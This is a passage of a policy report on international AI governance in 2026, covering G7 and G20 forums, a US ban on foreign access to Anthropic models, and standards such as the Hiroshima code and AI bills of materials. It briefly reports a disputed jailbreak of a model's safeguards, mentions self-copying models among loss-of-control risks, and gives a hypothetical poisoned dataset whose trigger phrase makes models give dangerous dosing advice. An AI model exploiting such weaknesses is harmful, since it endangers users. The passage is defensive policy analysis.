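The lunch produced no formal institution and no joint declaration on access to frontier models, a contentious issue after the US government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. President Macron promised that a group of democracies would build a platform to define common standards, and Politico reported that ministers would meet in September to shape it.

OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who had proposed a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A week later Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a different kind of body with G7 counterparts. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*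 (2026) describes it as an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release.

The ministers finally met online on 20 October. France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. It raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's four groups on digital policy and cybersecurity, especially if a serious development affected several of them at once. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report on the meeting, points out that the ministers did not decide to create the group. France preferred to draw on existing organisations, such as the OECD and the standards bodies, with voluntary help from developers and independent experts.

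In the October text, France listed unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, a risk missing from the ministers' May text. Ministers also discussed what developers could do about risks before a model goes on the market as well as afterwards. This could be an example of expert advice changing what governments write, but it is hard to say whose advice it was, because the executives had been to Evian in June and warnings about the dangers of AI had caused widespread alarm in September. The October text is also a chair's statement, so it doesn't show that Washington accepts the point.

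On 9 November, companies and campaigners joined governments in a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They said they were building on efforts that included the G7 meeting at Evian. However, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, two of which, Canada and France, belong to the G7. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta were not on the list, which remained open to new signatories.

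Five months after the lunch, discussion of testing had become more serious, and a coalition that did not include the American government had promised to act on it. The G7 as a whole had not set up a forum or commissioned an assessment.

### The talks on comparing risk assessments

In May, the digital ministers had planned more modest talks on making risk assessment frameworks comparable. The talks were to begin during France's presidency and include government testing bodies from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

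The plan addresses a real problem, because small differences in method can produce very different results. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 20 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. A testing body that allows one attempt will put the model's chance of success at 20 percent. One that allows ten, and counts the test as a success if any attempt works, will put it at 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a minister who sees only the figures might think that the model had become much more dangerous between tests, or that one of the testers was incompetent.

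It is unclear whether the talks have taken place in the form the ministers planned. Their October meeting covered the subject, but only G7 governments and the OECD attended that part. The Paris gathering in November had the right mixture of people and reached a similar goal, though most of the governments that signed were from outside the G7. France's presidency ends on 31 December, and the ministers did not say who would continue the discussions after that.

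### Three bodies outside the forums

Most of the organised expertise on AI safety sits elsewhere. Three bodies matter most, and none of them belongs to the G7 or G20.

| Body | Who takes part | Mandate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 independent experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate an advisory panel | Review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | Second full report, February 2026 |
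| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from one country or employer | Summarise research in a way that informs policy without prescribing it | A yearly report, the first due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government testing bodies; the founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States | Develop and compare methods of testing advanced AI | Three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 |

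The International AI Safety Report comes closest to what Canada and France wanted in 2018. Governments commissioned it at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Britain has provided the secretariat. Governments' nominees can comment on drafts, but the experts decide what goes in. This makes it more independent than the climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But a government can ignore a text it never approved. The United States backed the first full report, published in January 2025, but declined to back the second.

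Bengio also signed November's Paris declaration on behalf of LawZero, a non-profit he founded. This was not improper, but a government that wanted to dismiss the report could use it to argue that the chair was a campaigner.

The UN panel has a better claim to represent the world. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel covers many of the same topics as the International AI Safety Report, so governments could choose whichever suits them, or waste experts' time on both. GPAI and the OECD took four years to resolve a similar overlap through their merger.

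The International Network runs joint tests of AI models, the work that the G7's experts are least able to do. Governments announced it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the first joint test, that November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried a common approach on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, testing its general knowledge, accuracy and performance in several languages. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The third covered AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and included tests for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cyberattacks. Its organisers were more interested in how to run such a test than in how the models performed.

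These exercises help testers agree on methods, which the G7 ministers said in May they wanted. But the exercises are not safety inspections. The members picked models that were already public, and joining the Network doesn't give a testing body the right to see a model before its release.

France included the International Network among the organisations whose work the G7 should use in October. The Japanese account of that list includes neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel. The omission may mean little, but the American government has kept its distance from both while remaining in the Network, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The American government seems more comfortable with measurement than with an outside panel's interpretation of the results.

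### Can a forum house expertise?

GPAI's history supports the view that the G7 and G20 can commission and receive expertise but can't maintain a body of experts themselves. The G7 came up with the idea for GPAI, but the OECD had to keep it going. The G20's best recent experience also supports this view, since South Africa got a useful answer on AI in finance by asking the Financial Stability Board.

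The Cyber Expert Group does not fit this view easily. It has produced guidance for most of a decade under changing presidencies, without its own secretariat. It can do this because finance ministries and central banks pay its members, who would have to track threats to banks even if the G7 did not exist. An informal forum can therefore keep a group of officials together if their employers need the work anyway. It can't run a testing laboratory this way, because a laboratory needs shared equipment and full-time staff. A scientific panel whose members all worked for G7 governments would also struggle to convince others that it was independent.

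Defenders of the forums can fairly reply that expertise is wasted if busy officials don't act on it, and that only leaders can make them. Kirton adds that executives can tell an American president directly that the United States needs its allies to keep its networks safe. Leaders' attention did help to start the International AI Safety Report and the International Network, but this happened at Bletchley Park and Seoul, in a separate series of AI summits. The defenders' argument therefore supports involving leaders, but not using the G7 or G20 in particular. Leaders can also give weak instructions. An official asked to act "as appropriate", with no deadline, can reasonably give the request low priority.

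Canada's proposal would combine the two views by having leaders found a body and specialists run it. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. At Evian he had already compared a possible AI forum to that board, according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. The comparison has a limit, because the Financial Stability Board can leave the inspection of banks to its members, while few countries have an authority that can demand to examine an AI model before its release. The G7 can't give a technology stability board that power, so the board would have to wait for its members to pass laws at home, and until then it could test only what companies chose to show it.

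## Bringing disagreements between governments into the open

Canada's stability board would need governments to agree on who may examine a frontier model, but in June 2026 the G7 governments could not agree even on who may use one. Critics of the forums argue that such disputes stay hidden when every member must consent to a text. Defenders reply that leaders discover them sooner by talking in private.

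To identify a dispute properly, a forum has to establish who objects to what, and whether the governments differ over facts, values or interests. It can do this without settling the dispute. A mediator helps the parties towards an agreement, and a bargain or a ruling settles the dispute.

Suppose two governments argue about whether banks should have a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether criminals could get past the model's safeguards, in which case a joint test would help. Their interests may differ because only one country's banks already have the model, in which case they need a bargain. Or one may believe that a government should be able to block a dangerous product, while the other believes that the choice belongs to the company. No test will resolve that last disagreement, and officials who mistake it for a technical problem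 could waste a year on evaluation methods.

### How dissent shows in a text

Negotiators mark disputed wording with square brackets and remove them before publication, so outsiders have to infer disagreements from the final text. Some signs of dissent are much more informative than others.

| Sign | Example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verb | G7 leaders at Evian asked finance ministers to "further discuss" AI | Nobody promised to act, for whatever reason |
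| Qualifier | They asked cyber experts to share information "as appropriate" | Someone may have wanted a way out |
| Omitted subject | They left access to American models out of the same statement | Nothing, unless the reader already knows about the dispute |
| Chair's statement | France's October 2026 text on frontier model security | Members may not all have agreed, but not who objected |
| Partial endorsement | China and the G20 finance ministers' statement, September 2026 | Who objected, and to which subjects |
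| Refusal to sign | The United States and Britain at the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Who objected, but not why |

Weak verbs and phrases like "as appropriate" are the least reliable signs of disagreement. They can hide a dispute, but officials also use them out of habit or because nobody has worked out what to do.

G7 digital ministers concealed a disagreement this way in May 2026. In their declaration, they acknowledged that growing use of AI would put more pressure on electricity grids, but said little else about AI's environmental effects. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* describes energy as a key sticking point with the United States in months of negotiations. The French minister, Anne Le Henanff, told reporters that when the talks began, Washington had not accepted that the issue needed discussing.

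G20 finance ministers left a clearer record in September. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China agreed to only part of their statement and objected to language about global trade imbalances and debt sustainability. An outsider can see who objected and to what, but not whether China disputed the economic analysis or disliked its implications for a country with a large trade surplus. G7 leaders had expressed concern about imbalances at Evian without any such reservation, but China did not attend, so that meeting could not bring out its disagreement.

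Guest countries can also withhold support, and few people notice. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) names Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries at Evian. Of these, only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the leaders' statement on growth. Brazil and India may have objected to something in it, or the French may not have asked them to support it.

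Disagreement is much easier to see when a government refuses to sign a joint statement. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, which was outside the G7 and G20. Five G7 members signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough about national security. The list of signatories did not show that the two governments had nearly opposite complaints.

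Forums that work by consensus can also name a dissenter in their texts. At Taormina in Italy in 2017, G7 leaders recorded that the United States was reviewing its climate policy and could not join the others in supporting the Paris Agreement. In February 2023, India's G20 presidency added a footnote to a finance ministers' document, stating that all members except Russia and China had agreed to two paragraphs on the war in Ukraine. Neither forum appears to have named a dissenter in a text on AI.

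### The models withdrawn before Evian

The G7's most serious disagreement about AI in 2026 began three days before the Evian summit. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on general release, while only selected customers could use the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

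The ban came from the Commerce Department's letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies as an "is informed" notice, a confidential instruction that a particular company now needs a licence to export something. Kirton, writing during the summit, wrongly attributed the ban to an executive order signed by President Trump. Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, but it called for voluntary testing before release and, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out, stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

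The mistake matters because executive orders are normally public, whereas this letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, the second day of the summit. The department had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied the ban to citizens of every country and did not explain which military uses it had in mind. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An ally that wanted to object therefore had very little information about what it was objecting to.

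Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a working cyberweapon possible. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

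More testing might have helped with this, and at least one other G7 government had evidence to offer. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the teams that spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. According to Anthropic, none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

### What the allies asked for

The dispute between governments was mainly about interests. The other members wanted the models back, but they did not all want the same thing.

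Britain wanted an exemption. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend before the summit lobbying the White House and heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An unnamed American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical". (The remark comes by way of Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026), a conservative outlet sympathetic to the administration.)

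Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the ban stopped this days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the lunch with company heads, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, argued that Europe and America use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, so both would gain if Europeans could use the best models. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted the technology to be available to all countries, The National reported.

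Mark Carney said on 14 June that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that countries would be at fault if they did not now diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Emmanuel Macron was more critical, warning that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would end up damaging its own AI companies (ICT Business, *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*).

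These positions are hard to combine. Washington could have granted Britain's request while keeping the ban on France, and Carney's advice would be sound even if the ban ended the next day.

At the opening dinner, delegates discussed, mainly with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models despite the ban, which might have satisfied several of them. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports diplomats as saying that the partners could be countries or companies. Approving France as a country might have let its ministries, banks and universities all use Mythos, whereas if Washington approved companies one by one, it could have admitted a single French bank and nobody else in France.

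The company heads' proposal for a US-led standards forum was also partly about access. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters after the lunch that setting standards would be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Allies would accept American leadership on standards in exchange for a more dependable supply of models, which is a bargain over interests even if engineers do most of the work.

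G7 leaders mentioned none of this in their statement on growth, which contained their instructions on frontier models. Their call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" comes in a passage about energy and other commodities, so it does not appear to be a rebuke to the Commerce Department. In a passage on non-market economic policies, a phrase that diplomats use mainly for China's policies, the leaders also promised to reduce "excessive dependencies" and address "the risk of technology leakage". Each side could find its own concern there, since the allies were worried about dependence and the Americans about leakage.

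### What became of trusted partners

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The same phrase was used at Evian, but Chatham House notes that all of these partners were American. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new evaluation of their "diversion risks", the danger that they would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 was publicly available again by 1 July, and Anthropic was working with the US government to give some foreign partners access to Mythos.

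The allies therefore recovered much of what they had lost, even though there was no G7 scheme. Lutnick credited Anthropic's work with the US government on the risks. But the governments had not agreed on what should happen next time, and it soon became clear that the underlying disagreement remained. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

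In late September the White House asked developers to stop giving their new models to Britain's AI Security Institute. It argued that the developers were American and that the first safety checks should take place in the United States, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the White House had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

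By December the trusted partners idea appears to have produced no G7 scheme, but governments had made smaller arrangements outside the G7. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share more information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* lists Britain and Japan as the only other G7 members to sign. The declaration is about protecting sensitive technology and does not promise access to any model.

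### Do private talks expose disputes sooner?

The Evian summit is good evidence for the critics. Someone who read only its growth statement would not know that the leaders' governments were in the middle of a dispute about AI.

The lunch is also poor evidence for the defenders. Anthropic had announced the ban on the Friday evening, Carney had discussed it in public on the Sunday, and Britain had reportedly received its refusal over the same weekend, so the leaders did not need a private meeting to learn that they disagreed. Attendees told Politico that the lunch was collaborative, with little sign of the dispute. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led talks that day on how trusted partners might deploy the models. The participants seem to have discussed a remedy without arguing about their disagreement.

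This may have been sensible, because the Europeans wanted several things from Trump, who had just called Anthropic a "radical left" company. The night before the lunch, he had joined the other leaders in a statement promising stronger sanctions on Russia. Jones (2026), in *G7 aligns on Ukraine in rare moment of unity*, expected Europeans to regard this as a major win. A public argument about AI could have put that agreement at risk. There is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way, but when a summit covers many subjects, governments have a reason to keep quiet about the ones where they expect to lose.

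The defenders have a better case in the energy negotiations. Officials who have to agree on a sentence must find out whether the others will accept it, and the French learned during the talks that the Americans did not think AI's energy use needed discussing. The French set out only to persuade them that it did, and Le Henanff said they had succeeded. Without a text to negotiate, the Americans might never have had to state their position.

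Private drafting can therefore show the governments involved where they disagree, but others learn much less from it. Legislators, companies and countries outside the talks depend on press conferences, leaks and unnamed diplomats. These sources revealed a good deal about the June dispute, but they are a poor substitute for a record of each government's objections. Even a specialist who follows the G7 closely got the legal basis of the ban wrong.

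### Two forums with a public record

Governments keep a public record of their disagreements over product rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), in its Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade. If a planned product rule could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard, the government must notify the other members while the rule is still a draft. They normally have 60 days to comment. A member that still objects can raise a "specific trade concern" at one of the committee's regular meetings. Its delegate explains the objection, other members can support it, and the government responsible replies. WTO staff number each concern and publish minutes that name the speakers, so anyone can follow the argument from one meeting to the next.

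The committee does not decide who is right, so a member that wants a ruling has to bring a separate legal case. Most concerns never get that far. The committee kept working after December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021, almost three years before the law came into force, which gave other governments a chance to object while legislators could still change it.

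The committee would have been little use in the Anthropic dispute, however. It deals with product requirements and how companies prove they meet them, whereas the Commerce Department had required a licence for foreign access. Harvard Law Review considers it an open question whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. WTO members can challenge export controls by other routes, as China did in December 2022 over American restrictions on chips, but the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge its national security.

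The G7 could borrow the committee's method without its legal powers. OECD staff could keep a numbered list of objections, naming the government that raised each one. But the members would have to agree to publish it, and any government that expected to be embarrassed could refuse.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, far more than the G7 or G20. The General Assembly created it along with the UN scientific panel and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to dilute their views to reach a joint text. However, a summary can attribute an objection to "some delegations" without naming them. The Dialogue's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which gives a government that restricts a model on security grounds an excuse not to discuss the restriction there.

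A week before the Geneva meeting, Chatham House expected America's AI strategy to be "the elephant in the room". It also warned that a trusted partners scheme would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access to the best models and those without. The countries that Washington would leave out have the most reason to object to such a scheme. They can speak at the G7 only if the presidency invites them, but they have a right to speak at the Dialogue.

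## Sharing best practice

Governments that disagree about who may use a frontier model can still learn from one another how to test it and protect it from theft. In their May 2026 declaration, G7 digital ministers used the phrase "best practices" four times but did not explain what makes a practice best.

Strictly speaking, a best practice is a method with evidence that it works better than the alternatives. Suppose an AI developer lets employees copy a model's weights only if a colleague approves. If most developers have this rule, it is a common practice, whether or not it has ever stopped a theft. It becomes a best practice once someone shows that it stops more thefts than an alternative such as a password alone. "Protect the weights" is only a principle, because it is a goal without a method. A standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed and that people can check against,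 though the body may have had little evidence that the method works.

The approval rule would spread in five steps. First, someone has to find it, which is hard because companies keep their security arrangements secret. Second, someone has to test it, perhaps by paying hackers to try to steal a dummy file with and without the rule in force. Third, someone has to write it down in enough detail for a stranger to copy, including who may approve a request overnight. Fourth, other companies have to adopt it. Fifth, someone has to revise it when thieves learn to impersonate the approving colleague. G7 governments have mostly worked on writing practices down and getting others to adopt them, and have left the testing to companies and government institutes.

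### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The main attempt to share best practice so far is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023. It lists 11 voluntary actions for developers to take in proportion to the risks.

| Actions | Subject | Could a company follow them as written? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Finding and reducing risks before and after release | Partly. Action 1 names the risks to test for and calls for both internal and independent testing, but sets no pass mark. Action 2 suggests rewards for people who report flaws. |
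| 3 | Public reports on what a system can and cannot do | Mostly. A report should accompany every significant new release, and the code lists what to put in it. |
| 4 and 5 | Sharing information about incidents; publishing risk policies | Partly. A company can publish a policy, but it decides for itself what information is "appropriate" to share. |
| 6 | Security | Mostly. The measures include limited access to weights, a programme to detect insider threats and a process for handling vulnerabilities. |
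| 7 | Marking AI-generated content | Partly. The mark should identify the service or model, but only "where technically feasible". |
| 8 and 9 | Research on risks; AI for climate, health and education | No. Both name goals. |
| 10 and 11 | Technical standards; data quality, privacy and intellectual property | No. Companies should take "appropriate" measures. |

Action 3 is the easiest to check. The report should describe the safety evaluations, the system's important limitations and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both a company and its critics can tell whether the company has published such a report.

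Action 1 is the most relevant to severe risks. Its list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. G7 governments had therefore recognised a form of the loss-of-control problem in 2023, although their digital ministers left it out in May 2026. But the code has no threshold. If a developer finds that its model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen in three attempts out of 100, it can't use the code to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop.

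Almost any large developer could truthfully say that it already follows actions 8 to 11, because nearly all of them do some safety research and have some project in health or education.

The code is also weak on evidence. The drafters did not show that any method works better than another, and they endorsed at least one that was still in doubt. Action 7 recommends watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but researchers had shown by 2023 that paraphrasing could remove them from text. The drafters allowed for this by asking companies to invest in research on the subject.

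The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to review and update it. Three years later, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo of the OECD still describe the same 11 actions in *Inside AI risk management* (2026). The OECD has instead revised the questionnaire through which companies report on the code, partly to take account of AI agents. This sensibly avoids reopening a text that seven governments and the EU had to agree on, but a company that reads only the code will find nothing about agents.

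### Influence on rules and companies

The code has had its clearest influence in Japan, which led the work on it. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, tell developers of advanced systems to follow the code. Like the code, the guidelines are voluntary.

The Hiroshima code's influence on EU law is harder to establish. The AI Act directs the EU's AI Office to take account of international approaches when it organises codes of practice, so the Hiroshima code could have influenced those codes. In *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter (2026) report that the French non-profit CeSIA compared the revised questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. CeSIA found that 80 percent of the questions touched on EU requirements and that 58 percent of those aligned strongly or partly, which is about 46 percent of all the questions (0.80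 × 0.58).

A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it, as Ségerie and Salter note. But the overlap doesn't show who influenced whom. The OECD revised its questionnaire after the EU had published its code of practice, so either could have borrowed from the other, or both could have taken ideas from the companies.

Two leading developers have publicly linked their own policies to the Hiroshima Process. Anthropic says it uses the Hiroshima reporting framework to report on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Google links the process to its model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits. Both companies were already doing this work before the code, which gave them another place to describe it. Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023, a month before the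 code, and Google researchers proposed model cards in 2018.

The G7 itself has reused the code. France's October 2026 chair's statement, as 春夏冬 reports it, includes a passage on reducing risks before and after release that follows the wording of the code's action 1 almost exactly. The substance of the passage was therefore three years old, though it might look like a response to the alarms of 2026.

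### The Friends Group

In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the "spirit" of the process. It had 66 members in March 2026 and 70 by August. Companies and other organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 52 in October 2026.

The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that 34 of the group's 66 members attended, with 190 participants in all, including ministers from nine countries. The meeting produced an action plan for the following year.

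The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) organised the plan around AI governance and the use of AI. An annex describes 20 contributions, some of which could spread a specific practice. Singapore offered a session on managing the risks of AI agents, where participants could suggest real cases for its national framework. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Thailand arranged to test a prototype of the OECD's policy toolkit with Southeast Asian governments.

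Singapore and Japan are jointly leading the most promising project, a comparison of the Hiroshima code with the AI governance guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. An official in Jakarta or Hanoi is more likely to use a guide that their government helped to write than a code from a group it doesn't belong to. The comparison could show them which of the code's 11 actions the ASEAN guide already covers.

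Much of the rest is publicity or general training. Autodesk, a design software company, listed its existing transparency cards and its free software for students. The Business Software Alliance offered its policy recommendations for faster AI adoption. Only two of the 20 contributions came from governments outside the G7, Singapore's and Thailand's, and no country promised to make its developers follow the code. 春夏冬 makes a similar criticism, that a larger group does not by itself lead more organisations to report on what they do.

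### A bill of materials for AI

The G7's cybersecurity agencies have written something much more specific. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. If someone discovers a flaw in one component, the program's users can check whether their software contains it. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, argued in 2023 that such lists should also cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

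G7 agencies agreed on the idea in June 2025. Their experts, led by Germany and Italy, worked out the details from August 2025 to February 2026. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 minimum elements, grouped into seven clusters, to be added to those of an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata, about the inventory itself (10) | Author; version; data format name; data format version; author's signature; tool name; tool version; generation context; timestamp; dependency relationship |
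| System (9) | Name; components; producer; version; timestamp; data flow; data usage; input and output properties; intended application area |
| Models (13) | Name; identifier; version; timestamp; producer; description; hash value; hash algorithm; properties; input and output properties; training properties; licence; external references |
| Datasets (10) | Name; description; content; identifier; hash; provenance; statistical properties; sensitivity; dependency relationship; licence |
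| Infrastructure (2) | Software; hardware |
| Security (4) | Controls; compliance; cybersecurity policy information; links to databases of known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators (2) | Security metrics; operational performance |

Much of this depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so the hash identifies the file like a fingerprint.

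Suppose a hospital runs 40 AI systems and has an inventory for each. Researchers announce that someone has planted false records in one copy of a public medical dataset, and that models trained on that copy give dangerous dosing advice whenever a certain phrase appears. The hospital could trace the problem in four steps.

1. It searches the dataset entries for the corrupted copy's hash and finds two models. Models trained on the clean copy have a different hash in their inventories, so the hospital can leave them alone.
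2. It searches the model descriptions, which should record what each model was built from, and finds a third model that a supplier made by retraining one of the two.
3. It checks the system components and finds that five of its 40 systems contain at least one of the three models.
4. It looks at the data flows and intended uses of those five systems. Four sort incoming mail and one advises doctors on prescriptions, so the hospital switches that one off first.

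Without the inventories, the hospital would have to write to every supplier and wait for the answers.

The search could still miss the corrupted data if a supplier had saved it in another format, because the hash would be different. The hospital would then have to rely on the supplier's account of where the data came from. Authors can also mark some entries as unknown, and companies that sell access to closed models rarely disclose their training data in this much detail. The search also depends on someone discovering the flaw first. The working group acknowledges that an inventory is not enough and must be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

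The experts considered adding an element on how autonomously a system can act, which would help a user judge how much damage a compromised agent could do. They recognised its importance but left it out, partly because some countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements. This is a significant gap in a list written in 2026, when companies are giving agents access to email and payments.

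Two G7 texts also classify the openness of models differently, which is a small failure of coordination. The working group suggests using the licence entry to say whether a model is "open weight, open architecture, open data or open training". Seventeen days later, G7 digital ministers approved their four tiers of openness. A supplier that wants to follow both texts will have to describe the same model in two ways.

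Even this list does not yet meet the evidence standard for a best practice, because it rests on expert consensus. The experts cite no trial in which organisations with such inventories found flaws faster. But a company could follow the list immediately, which is not true of most of the Hiroshima code.

The list also has a reasonable chance of adoption, because it builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), which software companies already produce. A briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), advises that the list could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. In July, agencies from Australia, the Czech Republic and India joined several G7 agencies in publishing CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software in general, so governments outside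 the G7 are already working on the underlying method. So far there is little public evidence that suppliers provide the AI version or that customers ask for it.

### Small firms and synthetic content

The G7's tools for small firms are mostly meant to get them to use AI. In Montréal in December 2025, ministers issued the *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which lists actions for businesses and policymakers. In 2026 they added a readiness tool, developed with the OECD, that helps a firm assess its knowledge and digital systems. They plan to offer it on a G7 training website.

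Cybersecurity agencies prefer to put less of the security burden on small firms. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) argued in its May declaration that technology vendors should make their products secure by design. This is probably more realistic than expecting small firms to learn how to defend a chatbot.

G7 governments also plan to keep sharing technical advances in detecting synthetic content (text, images, sound or video generated by AI). France contributed a "meta-detector", an open-source tool that combines the results of several detectors. Suppose three detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine photographs, and their errors are independent. If the tool flags a photograph only when at least two of them flag it, it will wrongly flag about 0.7 percent of genuine photographs (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). The improvement will be smaller if the detectors learned from similar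 data and so make similar mistakes. Sharing the code lets other governments measure the improvement themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum and ISO/IEC 42001

Companies and standards bodies also write down good practice for AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports on questions such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and how to set the threshold at which a developer should add safeguards. Action 1 of the Hiroshima code leaves these questions open.

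The Forum's members have the best evidence because they have tried the methods on their own unreleased models. In 2025 they also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which helps reduce companies' secrecy about useful practices. They can issue new guidance without waiting for a summit. But outsiders can't see most of the underlying data, and the members have the same commercial stake in the rules as the company heads had at Evian.

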